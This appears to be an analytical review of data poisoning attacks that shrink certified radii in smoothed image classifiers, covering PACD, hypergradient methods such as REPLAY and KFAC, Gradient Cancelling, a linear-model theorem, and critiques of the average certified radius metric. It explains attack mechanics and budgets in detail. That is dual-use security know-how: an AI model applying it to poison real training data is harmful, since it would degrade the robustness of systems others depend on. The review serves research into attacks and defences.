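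Deep networks have many minima, and even at a minimum the Hessian usually has no inverse. Suppose a unit passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, as in most image classifiers. Doubling the weights that feed into the unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. The training loss is therefore flat along this direction, and inverting the Hessian would require dividing by a curvature of zero. ApproxGrad avoids outright failure because it only reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation, which it can do even when no exact solution exists. Adding a penalty on large weights removes this flat direction but does not make the loss convex.

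The derivation also requires the slope of the training loss to be zero, which ten training steps rarely achieve. In the one-weight example, ten gradient steps of size 0.1 from v = 0 bring the weight to 0.89 instead of 1, and the formula gives 0.45 instead of 0.5. According to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks*, attacks that use the same theorem against regression models train the model to convergence for every hypergradient. This takes too much computation for neural networks, and Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) say in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that the usual practice is to use the current, unconverged weights.

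PACD's hypergradient is therefore a heuristic for choosing which way to move the pixels. The evidence that it works is experimental. When Mehra and colleagues trained new networks on the final poisoned data, the certified radii fell.

### The cost, and why PACD stopped at CIFAR-10

ApproxGrad computes one hypergradient in O(VT) time, where V is the number of weights and T is the number of lower-level updates. Inverting the Hessian directly would take O(V³) time. Memory use does not grow with T because ApproxGrad needs only the current weights.

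However, the attack needs many hypergradients. If each of the 50 epochs is a full pass through the 4,500 poisoned ship images in batches of 20, the attacker makes about 11,000 updates and takes about 112,000 training steps. That is five times as many training steps as the victim takes in 100 epochs, and the attacker also runs an equal number of solver steps.

Mehra and colleagues left ImageNet for future work because the optimisation would have to run over a very large number of batches. ImageNet's 1,000 classes add to the difficulty. In CIFAR-10, a tenth of every batch belongs to the target class. If 200 images were drawn from ImageNet in their natural proportions, only about one batch in five would contain an image of the target class, so most training steps would involve no poison.

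### Differentiating through the whole training run

Unrolling treats training as one long computation and differentiates through its steps, so the attacker need not assume that the victim reaches a minimum. Poisoning attacks have long used this approach. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) traces bilevel attacks on neural networks from back-gradient descent to MetaPoison, which succeeded against Google's Cloud AutoML service.

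Unrolling gives the exact derivative for the steps it covers. In the one-weight example, unrolling the ten steps from v = 0 gives 0.40, which is correct for a victim who stops after ten steps. Unrolling 50 steps gives 0.50, the same as the implicit formula. Liao and colleagues show that the two methods agree when the unrolling starts at a minimum, continues indefinitely and uses a small enough step size. A short unrolling takes little compute, but the derivative it gives is for a victim who barely trains.

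Unrolling many training steps takes a lot of memory because the calculation goes backward from the trained network to the first step and needs the weights from each step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that the most direct version would have to store terabytes of data even for MNIST. Storing only the network's state after each step takes less memory, but still too much for large models.

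Their algorithm, REPLAY, divides the training run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and recreates the other states when it needs them. To go backward through the last segment, it reruns training from that segment's saved state, dividing the segment again if it is still too long to hold in memory. It then deletes those states and moves to the previous segment. For a run with 1,024 states and k = 32, REPLAY never stores more than 64 states and repeats the training run about twice. With k = 2, it stores at most 20 but repeats the run about ten times. The recreated states have to match the originals, so the attacker must fix the order of the data and every other random choice. *GUILD* (2026) applies the method outside poisoning, to measure how each training demonstration affects a robot's behaviour.

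REPLAY differentiates the actual training run, so it does not need a convex loss or a converged network. But Engstrom and colleagues found that for ordinary training procedures the exact derivatives were often infinite and generally did not help in choosing better data. The trained network responds so erratically to small changes in the data that the derivative at one point is a poor guide to the response a short distance away. They measured how smooth the response was by training three times on slightly different images and checking whether the weights kept moving in the same direction. A wider network, average pooling instead of max pooling, normalisation before each activation and a smaller final output all made the response smoother, with a small loss of accuracy.

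With these changes, they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier by altering 1,000 of its 40,000 training images, or 2.5%. At every step, they trained a new network from random weights on reshuffled data, computed the exact hypergradient (which they call a metagradient), and adjusted the poisoned images in the direction that raised the loss on held-out images. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, reduced it only to 91% under the same conditions.

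An attacker does not control how the victim trains, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained an ordinary, unsmoothed classifier on the poisoned data. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The poison did about a quarter less damage than under the training method it was computed for, but still much more than earlier attacks had done.

### Gradient Cancelling

Gradient Cancelling, from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoids the hypergradient altogether. The attacker first finds bad weights directly, by altering a cleanly trained network until it performs poorly. Then the attacker searches for poisoned data that would make training stop at those weights. If g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the training loss on the clean and poisoned data at the chosen weights, and λ is the poisoned share of the data,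 the condition is

(1 − λ) g_clean + λ g_poison = 0

Finding weights that make a classifier inaccurate is not hard, but getting the victim's training to arrive at them is. Directly changing the weights of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST by half their overall size reduced its accuracy from 99% to 73%. An earlier poisoning attack that added 3% poisoned data moved the weights further, but reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point.

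Lu and colleagues proved that, for many classifiers, an attacker with too little poisoned data cannot make training produce a chosen set of weights. In logistic regression, a single poisoned example can contribute at most about 0.28 to the gradient along the direction of the target weights. If clean examples contribute an average of 0.028 each in the opposite direction, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Restricting the poison to small changes can only raise this threshold. However, the result applies to one chosen set of weights, and an attacker who only wants to worsen performance can choose among many.

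Lu and colleagues reported more damage from Gradient Cancelling than Engstrom and colleagues did, because Engstrom and colleagues required every poisoned example to be a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

### Faster estimates of the Hessian

Liao and colleagues kept the implicit formula and improved its weakest step, the multiplication by the inverse Hessian. They used KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers and describes the curvature within each layer with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 weights, so its exact curvature matrix has 62.5 billion entries. KFAC replaces it with two 500 × 500 matrices, which have 500,000 entries in total, and inverts each separately. Adding a small constant along their diagonals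 ensures that the inverses exist.

They compared approximations on linear regression with 100 data points, where they could compute the true inverse Hessian. With 500 weights, conjugate gradients, a standard iterative solver, had an error of 30% after three iterations and 8% after ten. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to unrolling a single step, gave an error of 49%. KFAC's error was below 1%, but the comparison favours it because KFAC matches the Hessian exactly for linear regression. The experiment suggests that ten solver steps, the number used in PACD, may leave a substantial error in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

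Using KFAC in an existing poisoning attack that adds 3% poisoned data made the attack faster and stronger. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points, while the computing time fell from 21.5 hours to 6.2. For logistic regression on MNIST, the loss rose from 2.8 to 5.4 points. These losses are still small, and far below the 14 points that Engstrom and colleagues achieved with exact derivatives, although the two studies used different networks and different limits on the poison.

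Liao and colleagues also made unlearnable examples, which are training images altered slightly so that a model trained on them learns little of use. Their KFAC method reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 42% in 3.8 hours, while the conjugate-gradient version reduced it only to 78% in 11.5 hours. A simpler method that does not solve a bilevel problem reduced it to 33% in less than half an hour.

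### Bounded changes and certified radii

All these newer attacks aim at accuracy, and most of them do not keep the altered images close to the originals as PACD does:

| Attack | Images the attacker controls | Limit on each pixel value | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACD on CIFAR-10, Mehra and colleagues | all of one class, about 10% | within 0.03 of the original | certified radii of that class |
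| Metagradient descent, Engstrom and colleagues | 2.5% of the training set | anything from 0 to 1 | overall accuracy |
| KFAC poisoning, Liao and colleagues | 3% added to the training set | no original image; a network generates the poison from random noise | overall accuracy |
| KFAC unlearnable examples, Liao and colleagues | the whole training set | within 0.098 of the original | overall accuracy |

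Engstrom and colleagues also let the attacker change the labels, including to mixtures of several classes, so their attack is not clean-label. A person inspecting the data could notice the altered images. The fall from 92% to 78% therefore doesn't show what the same method could do within PACD's budget.

Nobody appears to have used REPLAY or KFAC to attack certified radii. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), which reviews work on randomized smoothing, still cites a bilevel attack from 2021 as its example of poisoning that damages certifiably robust models.

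Adapting REPLAY would take few changes in principle, because it works with any objective that is differentiable in the weights, including PACD's soft radius. The attacker would clip each pixel to within ε of its original value instead of to the range from 0 to 1. The attacker would also have to fix the Gaussian noise during training so that REPLAY could recreate the same states. Since the poison would have to work on a victim who draws different noise, the attacker would need fresh noise for each update to the poison, as Engstrom and colleagues used fresh weights.

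The computing time would depend heavily on the victim's training method, because each metagradient takes longer than a full training run. Based on the times Zhai and colleagues measured for a 110-layer network, 50 updates would take more than 65 hours against Gaussian augmentation and more than 3,000 hours against MACER. KFAC would take less computation because it does not need a full training run for each update. But Liao and colleagues chose their limit of 0.098 for unlearnable examples because most of the bilevel methods they tried did little damage below it, and PACD's limit for CIFAR-10 is less than a third of that. The two results are compatible, since PACD concentrates on one class and attacks a different quantity, but they make an independent replication of PACD at its small limit more valuable.

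## Why shifting a class's training points shrinks its certified radius

A hypergradient shows which way to move each pixel, but not why doing so shrinks certified radii. Mehra and colleagues derived the reason for a simple case with two classes of points on a line and a linear classifier trained with squared loss. The attacker's best strategy there is to move the target class's training points away from the other class. This widens the gap between the classes in the training data, but it also pulls the learned boundary closer to the target class's clean test points, which have not moved, so their certified radii shrink.

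### The certified radius of a linear classifier

On a line, a linear classifier is a threshold t. Suppose it assigns points below t to the target class and points above t to the rival. A correctly classified point x can then move up to |x − t| before its class changes.

Smoothing does not change the distance from a point x to the threshold. If that distance is d, Gaussian noise leaves x on the same side with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = d. With d = 1, p_A is 0.977 at σ = 0.5 and 0.841 at σ = 1, but the radius is 1 in both cases. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in any number of dimensions, a two-class linear classifier is identical to its smoothed version and its certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. An attacker can therefore shrink a linear model's certified radii only by moving the boundary closer to the clean points.

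### Theorem 1

Let the target class have n training points, with label −1 and mean m_T, and let the rival have n points, with label +1 and a larger mean m_R. The attacker may move each target point by at most ε. The victim then fits an output wx + b to the labels by minimising

Σ (wx_i + b − y_i)²

and the threshold is the point where the output is zero.

Mehra and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes the poison that minimises the average certified radius of clean points in the target class. If ε is smaller than the gap between the class means, the unique optimum is to move every target-class training point away from the other class by the full ε. If ε is larger than the gap, moving every point by ε towards the other class, and past it, is also locally optimal.

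The proof rests on where squared loss puts the threshold. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the errors sum to zero. The labels also sum to zero because the classes are the same size, and therefore so do the outputs. A linear function whose outputs average zero is zero at the average input, which gives

t = (m_T + m_R)/2

The threshold is halfway between the class means, regardless of how spread out the points are. Moving one target point down by a small amount δ lowers the target mean m_T by δ/n and the threshold t by δ/(2n). Every clean target point below the threshold then loses δ/(2n) of its radius. The effect is the same for every target training point, wherever it is, so the attacker gains by moving each one down by the maximum ε, which lowers the threshold by ε/2 in total.

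The other solution needs a budget large enough to move the target class's training points past the rival class. The slope w then changes sign, and the classifier assigns points above the threshold to the target class. Most clean target points are still below the threshold, so the model misclassifies them and their radius counts as zero. Pushing the altered points further up raises the threshold and leaves fewer clean target points on the correct side. On a line, a budget this large would usually be conspicuous, since it exceeds the average difference between the classes.

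### A worked example

If the target class's mean is at 0 and the rival's is at 2, the threshold is at 1, so a clean test point at 0 has a certified radius of 1. If the attacker moves every target training point down by 0.5, the target mean becomes −0.5 and the threshold moves to (−0.5 + 2)/2 = 0.75. The test point at 0 is still correctly classified, but its certified radius shrinks by a quarter, to 0.75.

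| Point | Radius before poisoning | Radius after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean target test point at 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Target training point moved from 0 to −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Rival test point at 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The altered training points have larger certified radii than before, so the target class would appear to improve if a developer validated the model on a held-out part of the poisoned data. The rival class actually improves, because the decision boundary has moved away from it.

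Gaussian augmentation doesn't help the victim here because the noise averages to zero over many training points, which leaves the class means, and therefore the threshold, unchanged. The attacker's shift doesn't average out because it has the same direction in every point.

The halfway rule holds only when the classes are the same size. CIFAR-10 has nine images of other classes for every ship, and squared loss places the threshold closer to the smaller class. Suppose the rival has nine times as many points and both classes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold in the example then starts at 0.44, and shifting the target class by 0.5 lowers it to 0.31. The boundary moves less than it did with equal classes, but the test point loses a larger share of its radius, 31%. The general formula shows that a small class's threshold moves in the same direction as the class whenever the clean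 model classifies that class's mean correctly.

Other methods behave similarly to squared loss when the whole class moves, even though squared loss is an unusual choice for a classifier and penalises points for being too far on the correct side. A maximum-margin classifier, which puts the threshold midway between the closest points of the two classes, also shifts its threshold by half the poison's shift. The methods differ when the attacker can move only some of the points.

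### Poisoning part of a class

Under squared loss, a class's points affect the threshold only through their mean, so moving fewer points farther can have the same effect as moving more points a shorter distance. Mehra and colleagues state in Corollary 2 that poisoning a fraction α of the target class with budget ε̃ has the same effect as poisoning all of it with budget αε̃. In the example, moving half the target points by 1.0 lowers the mean by 0.5 and puts the threshold at 0.75, just as moving all of them by 0.5 did. Moving half of them by 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.875, so the test point at 0 loses an eighth of its radius.

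By this rule, an attacker who controls a tenth of a class needs ten times the budget. On CIFAR-10 that would be 0.3 per pixel value, or about 77 brightness levels, which anyone would notice. The small attack aimed at one test image alters 500 of about 4,500 bird images by up to 0.06, which by the same rule corresponds to altering all of them by less than 0.007, under a quarter of the usual budget.

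If the attacker moves half of the target class's points away from a maximum-margin classifier's boundary, the boundary hardly changes, because the closest remaining points still determine its position. To shift it much, the attacker has to move all the target points nearest the rival class.

When only part of the training set is poisoned, a deep network's accuracy behaves more like that of a maximum-margin classifier. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) made unlearnable examples for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, almost the same as PACD's 0.03, and varied the share of training images they altered. Accuracy on clean test images was still near 89% with 60% of the training images altered, and it fell sharply only when the share exceeded 80%. A network trained on just the clean images did about equally well, which suggests that the altered images contributed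 little and did not stop the network from learning from the others.

Liu and colleagues explain this with the training gradients. They found that the average gradients on altered and clean images were nearly perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, a small training step on the mixture reduces the loss on clean data in proportion to the share of clean images, and the gradient from the altered images neither adds to that reduction nor counteracts it. In the one-dimensional model, the altered points do interfere, because all points affect the same threshold.

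Partial poisoning can leave a network's accuracy intact and still make it easier to fool. Liu and colleagues also attacked their trained networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. Before this attack, a network trained with half its images altered had 90% accuracy, and one trained on only the clean half had 88%. After a step of one brightness level, accuracy fell to 45% for the poisoned network and 60% for the clean one. These networks didn't use smoothing, and the altered images came from every class, so the experiment doesn't test Corollary 2 directly. But it suggests that the 80% threshold for accuracy need not apply to certified radii.

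### A check with two Gaussians

Mehra and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data drawn from two Gaussian distributions. Before poisoning, the theory predicts an ACR of 0.4243 for the target class, half the distance between the two means. With a budget of 0.1 in each of two coordinates, the class can move up to 0.1 × √2 along the diagonal. The boundary then moves half as far, by 0.1/√2, or about 0.071.

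The measured ACR fell from about 0.41 to about 0.36. The drop is somewhat smaller than predicted, but both values are within 0.02 of the predictions. Mehra and colleagues report the predicted value after poisoning as 0.3546, but their formula, 0.4243 − 0.1/√2, gives 0.3536, an error too small to affect the comparison.

This experiment is a useful check on the solver as well as the theory because the best possible poison is known, and PACD came close to it. The result is little evidence about images, though, since the data satisfy the theory's assumptions by design.

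### From a line to an image

If each of d pixel values changes by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is ε√d. Salman and colleagues used this conversion to turn ℓ2 certificates into ℓ∞ ones. PACD's budget on CIFAR-10 lets it change each pixel value by up to 0.03, so it can shift an image by up to 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66, in ℓ2 distance. The clean ACR of the ship class at σ = 0.25 was about 0.52, less than a third of that distance.

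If the linear account held exactly and the whole shift pointed straight away from the boundary, the boundary would move 0.83, past the average clean ship. This figure is calculated from what the budget permits rather than measured from the poison's effect. The shift reaches 1.66 only if the direction perpendicular to the boundary depends equally on every pixel value. If the weights in that direction followed a bell curve, as in a randomly chosen direction, the largest useful shift would be about 1.33. It would be much smaller for a classifier that relied on a few pixels.

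The noise need not mask the poison's effect, even though it is much larger than the poison in each pixel value. The boundary depends on a weighted sum over all the pixels, in which independent noise mostly cancels. At σ = 0.25, the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.25, while a poison that adds up along that direction can reach 1.66, more than six times as much.

### The boundary in deep networks

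Mehra and colleagues looked for the same boundary shift in trained networks. A deep network's certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, so they estimated that distance by attacking clean test images with Salman and colleagues' gradient method for smoothed classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the mean ℓ2 change needed to fool the smoothed classifier was 1.754 after clean training and 0.132 after training on poisoned data, 92% less.

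An attack can overestimate the distance because it may miss a shorter route across the boundary. Salman and colleagues found that the strength of their attack depends heavily on how many noisy copies it averages over at each step. With one copy, it did worse than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, and it kept improving up to about 128. The overestimate could also differ between the two models. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on unlearnable examples behave more linearly, and gradient attacks work best on such networks. Some of the fall from 1.754 to 0.132 could therefore come from the attack working better on the poisoned model.

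The certified radii limit how much an inefficient attack on the clean model could exaggerate the fall in distance. The true distance can't be smaller than a valid certified radius or larger than a change that fools the model. If the clean ACR of 0.52 and the attack results describe the same model and images, the true mean distance fell from at least 0.52 before poisoning to at most 0.132 afterwards, a drop of at least about 75%. Mehra and colleagues don't state how they treated images that the model misclassified before any change. If those counted as a distance of zero, part of the fall reflects lost accuracy.

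The linear account predicts that the boundary moves closer to the clean images, but so do other explanations, since any attack that greatly reduces robustness has to bring the boundary closer somewhere. Its more distinctive prediction is that the poison moves training images away from the rival classes. One could test this by passing the altered ships through a cleanly trained network. If the linear account is right, the network should classify them as ships more confidently than it does the originals.

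Theorem 1 can't fully explain the smaller radius in deep networks because their decision boundaries can bend. A linear classifier has a single threshold, so fitting the altered training points moves that threshold closer to the clean test points. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights could in principle classify the altered ships correctly and still leave a wide margin around unaltered ones, and the theorem doesn't explain why training fails to find such a solution. PACD also computes a different change for each image, and the theorem doesn't explain why thousands of separate changes should act like a single shift.

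### Shortcuts

Research on poisoning that reduces accuracy suggests a possible explanation. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier to predict the labels of CIFAR-10 images using only the changes that poisoning attacks had made to them. The classifier was right for 91.5% of the changes from one attack and all of the changes from the other four. The same kind of classifier reached only 50% accuracy on the clean images. The changes differed from image to image but still encoded the label in a simple way.

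Yu and colleagues concluded that networks learn this code instead of the harder features that define the objects, and then do badly on clean test images, which lack it. To check that such a code was enough to cause this, they generated simple patterns of this kind without solving an optimisation problem. Networks trained on images with these patterns did about as badly as networks trained on the output of existing attacks.

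The same interpretation fits the one-dimensional poison. Moving the target class's training points away from the rival class exaggerates the feature that separates the two, and the classifier sets its threshold for the exaggerated version. Clean test points have the feature only at its normal strength, so they fall closer to the threshold. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, proved a similar result for adversarial training in a simple linear setting, where exaggerating features that match the label destroys robustness and weakening them does no harm.

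If this reading applies to PACD, the network would partly rely on a pattern present in every poisoned ship. It would then label fewer noisy copies of a clean ship correctly, because the clean ship lacks that pattern, and the ship's certified radius would shrink. But Yu and colleagues studied attacks on accuracy that altered every class, so their results don't establish that PACD's changes contain such a pattern.

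Not every effective poison works through a pattern that a linear model can learn. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that a linear classifier trained on the changes made by one effective method, autoregressive poisoning, reached only about 40% accuracy on those same changes.

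## How far the certified radius falls, and what the average hides

The linear model explains why poisoning moves the decision boundary towards clean images of the target class, but finding out how far a deep network's certified radii shrink takes experiments. Mehra and colleagues found that the loss varied widely between settings. When the victim trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius (ACR) of the CIFAR-10 ship class fell from 0.521 to 0.059, a loss of 89%. In some settings on MNIST, the target class lost only about a quarter of its ACR.

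### The experiments

The two main target classes were the digit 8 in MNIST and ships in CIFAR-10. For MNIST, Mehra and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 500 units. Trained on clean images without noise, it classified 99.3% of test images correctly. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-20, which classified 85% correctly under the same conditions.

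They trained the networks from five sets of random starting weights, using the same training settings for clean and poisoned data. They then ran CERTIFY on 500 images of the target class drawn from the clean test set, with the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each. Certifying one model this way takes 50 million runs of the network.

Chance explains little of the larger falls. With 500 test images, an ACA of 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Differences between training runs matter more, especially after poisoning. For digit 8 with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.50, the ACR over three runs averaged 1.48 with clean training data (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.73 with poisoned data (standard deviation 0.10). The fall of 0.75 is still several times larger than either standard deviation.

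Altering a tenth of the training images might do some harm whatever the alteration. As a baseline, Mehra and colleagues therefore made a watermarked training set, in which they laid a faint picture of something else over each image of the target class:

watermarked image = 0.1 × (random image from another class) + 0.9 × (original image)

Clipping then keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. On MNIST, where ε is 0.1, clipping has no effect because the formula can't change a pixel value by more than that. On CIFAR-10, where ε is 0.03, clipping reduces any larger change to 0.03.

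The watermark matches the poison's maximum distortion, but it is a weak baseline because it moves the target class in the wrong direction for an attacker. Averaged over many images, mixing in 10% of other classes moves the target class's mean a tenth of the way towards theirs. In the one-dimensional example with class means at 0 and 2, the target mean would move to 0.2 and the threshold from 1 to 1.1, so a clean test point at 0 would have a larger certified radius. A stricter baseline would add one fixed random pattern, at the full budget, to every image of the class, to test whether any consistent shift does damage or only an optimised one.

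### Testing the claim of "more than 30%"

The abstract of the paper gives the result as a reduction of more than 30% in the target class's ACR for models trained with the three robust methods. The description of Mehra and colleagues' published code repeats the figure. It is right for many settings and too high for some:

| Dataset and target class | Training method | σ | Fall in ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
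| CIFAR-10, ship | Gaussian augmentation | 0.25 | 89% |
| MNIST, digit 8 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.50 | 51% |
| MNIST, digit 8 | SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 25–27% |
| MNIST, digit 8 | MACER | 0.75 | about 25% |

The certified radius falls by about a quarter or more in all four rows. The 30% figure is a poor guide to any particular case because it understates the damage to the ship class and overstates the damage to an MNIST model trained with SmoothAdv.

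The size of the attacker's budget does not explain the difference between the first and third rows. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.1 moves the image by up to 2.8 in ℓ2 distance, about three times the clean certified radius of a digit 8 at σ = 0.25. For ships, the largest possible move is 1.66, also about three times the clean radius, yet the attack on ships did more than three times as much damage. The rows differ in dataset, network and training method, so they don't show which of these made the MNIST model harder to poison.

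### All ten classes, and one image at a time

Mehra and colleagues also repeated the attack on every class, making one poisoned version of each dataset per class and training five networks on each version with Gaussian augmentation. ACR fell for all ten digits and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The attack's success therefore doesn't depend on the choice of ships and digit 8, at least against Gaussian augmentation, the only training method tested here. Each version poisoned only one class, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker poisoned several at once.

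The smaller attack alters 1% of CIFAR-10 to shrink the certified radius of a single test image. In tests on five randomly chosen bird images, it cut the average radius from 0.63 to 0.26, or by 59%, across three networks trained with Gaussian augmentation.

The radii fell by 0.37, about twice what the linear model could account for. Altering 500 of 4,500 bird images by 0.06 moves the mean of the bird images by at most 0.37 in ℓ2 distance, and the linear model's boundary would move by at most half of that, or 0.18. A likely reason for the larger fall is that a deep network can bend its boundary near one test image without changing it elsewhere, which a linear model can't do. But five targets is a small sample, and an attacker would need to know in advance which image to target.

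### What the average rewards

All the class-wide results rest on ACR, and Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it to evaluate randomized smoothing. They first prove that a classifier that ignores its input can have an ACR as large as one likes. Suppose a classifier returns the most common of K classes for every image. It is right on at least one image in K, and on those images every noisy copy gives the same answer. With N noisy copies and a permitted error rate α, each of those images gets a radius of σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), so

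ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

The right-hand side grows without limit as N grows, but so slowly that the theorem has little direct bearing on ordinary benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the trivial classifier's ACR is only 0.095. Raising it to 1 would take a number of copies about 350 digits long.

With only two classes, the problem appears at realistic sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare the trivial classifier, on a balanced dataset with σ = 1, with a classifier that has p_A = 0.9 on every image and is always right:

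| Noisy copies per image | ACR, trivial classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The classifier with the higher ACR changes twice as the number of copies grows. Beyond 200 copies, the trivial classifier's ACR remains higher. At the standard 100,000 copies, it is about 1.9, compared with less than 1.3 for the classifier that gets every image right.

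The ranking comes from the shape of Φ⁻¹. Near p_A = 1, a small gain in agreement adds more than 1,000 times as much radius as the same gain near p_A = 0.5. Below 0.5, a gain adds nothing. A training method can therefore raise its ACR by increasing agreement on easy images at the expense of hard ones.

Sun and colleagues found that existing methods can have a higher average certified radius (ACR) while certifying fewer images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, MACER had an ACR of 0.760 and Gaussian augmentation 0.534, yet MACER certified only 39.5% of test images at any radius, against 51.5% for Gaussian augmentation. They also used gradient size to measure how strongly each image affects the network's weights during training. Under Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.50, images with p_A below one half had gradients more than twice as large as those of other images. Under SmoothAdv, the two groups had gradients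 of nearly equal size.

They also tried to raise ACR by deliberately neglecting hard images. They started from Gaussian augmentation and, partway through training, discarded every training image whose p_A was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. At σ = 1.0, this removed 42% of the training set. They then showed the network the remaining easy images more often and searched for noise that would still fool it on those images. These networks had the highest ACR of the seven methods compared at all three noise levels, reaching 0.844 at σ = 1.0.

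At σ = 0.50, their network certified 29% of test images at radius 1.5, compared with 9% for Gaussian augmentation, but it classified fewer images correctly overall (59% against 69%). Whether that is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns certain people's faces.

Ranking methods by average certified radius (ACR) was widespread. A review of papers from four major conferences between 2020 and 2024 found ten that customised the base classifier and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based the claim on ACR alone, without certifying more images at every radius than earlier methods did.

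### Two ways to lose a quarter

The same weakness affects how one reads an attack. Consider a target class whose clean images all have p_A very close to 1 at σ = 0.25, so that each gets the largest radius the sampling allows. One poison makes the model misclassify a quarter of the images and leaves the others untouched. Another leaves every image correctly classified but lowers p_A to about 0.998. With 100,000 noisy copies, ACR falls by a quarter in both cases. With other sample sizes, the two attacks look quite different:

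| Noisy copies per image | Fall in ACR, a quarter of images misclassified | Fall in ACR, all images at p_A ≈ 0.998 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | about 2% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | about 33% |

With 100 copies, a p_A of 0.998 usually gives the same certified radius as a p_A of 1, because most images with that p_A still get 100 matching votes. A victim who certifies with few copies to save time would therefore hardly notice the second poison. The radii shrink more for a victim who uses a million copies, which give larger radii to begin with.

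The second attack still does real damage, because the poisoned model's prediction is no longer guaranteed to withstand a perturbation of size 0.8, as the clean model's was. Sun and colleagues criticize averaging the radii of many images into one score. For a single image, the smoothing theorem still guarantees that no perturbation smaller than the certified radius can change the prediction.

### The distribution of p_A

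Sun and colleagues recommend replacing ACR with certified accuracy at fixed radii, or with the full distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with many noisy copies. The distribution gives, for each p from 0.5 to 1, the share of test images that the base classifier gets right on at least a fraction p of noisy copies. One model is better than another if its share is higher at every p. If the curves cross, neither is better overall, and the choice depends on which radii matter.

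The curve then gives certified accuracy at any radius. The share of images certified at radius R is the share with p_A above Φ(R/σ) (*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, 2025). At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A above 0.977.

The curve can also be used to estimate certified accuracy with fewer samples, without running the network again. In an example from Sun and colleagues with σ = 1.0, 100 noisy copies and an error rate of 1%, certifying a radius of 0.5 takes a p_A of about 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the number of copies were unlimited. In their own model, 31.6% of images had a p_A that high, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. The accuracy lost with a smaller sample depends on how many images have a p_A between the two thresholds, so *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* makes no general claim about any one radius. Its theorem covers only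 the average loss over all thresholds.

To assess a poisoning attack, we would compare the curves of a cleanly trained model and a poisoned one. If the poisoned model's curve is lower at every p, the attack does harm at every radius and with any number of samples. If it is lower only near p = 1, the attack has mainly removed the largest radii.

### Rereading the attack's results

Mehra and colleagues reported ACR and ACA, which together give a rough idea of where the damage fell. Dividing ACR by ACA gives the mean radius of the images that still have a certificate for the right class. Φ(radius/σ) then converts that mean into a corresponding p_A. The results below are illustrative calculations, because the p_A that corresponds to an average radius is not the average p_A. All three rows are for σ = 0.25:

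| Setting | Mean radius of certified points, clean | Poisoned | Corresponding p_A, clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians, logistic regression with Gaussian augmentation | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| MNIST digit 8, SmoothAdv | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 ships, Gaussian augmentation | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.993 | 0.81 |

On the artificial two-Gaussian data, ACA fell only from 90% to 88%, so most of the drop in ACR came from smaller radii. One would expect this if the boundary moved a short way towards a class and crossed few of its points.

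The SmoothAdv result on MNIST resembles the second of the two hypothetical poisons. The mean radius of certified digits fell by 20%. Since ACR fell by 25–27%, the share of digits with a certificate must have dropped by only 5–10%. Roughly 16 in 100,000 noisy copies disagreed with the majority vote before poisoning and 200 in 100,000 afterwards, a twelvefold increase that still left 99.8% of copies in agreement.

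The sampling limit, which is unrelated to the poison, may also hide part of this fall. A mean of 0.90 suggests that many clean digits were near the limit of 0.95, so their true radii may have been larger. If so, more samples would have raised the clean ACR more than the poisoned one, and the measured fall would have exceeded 25–27%.

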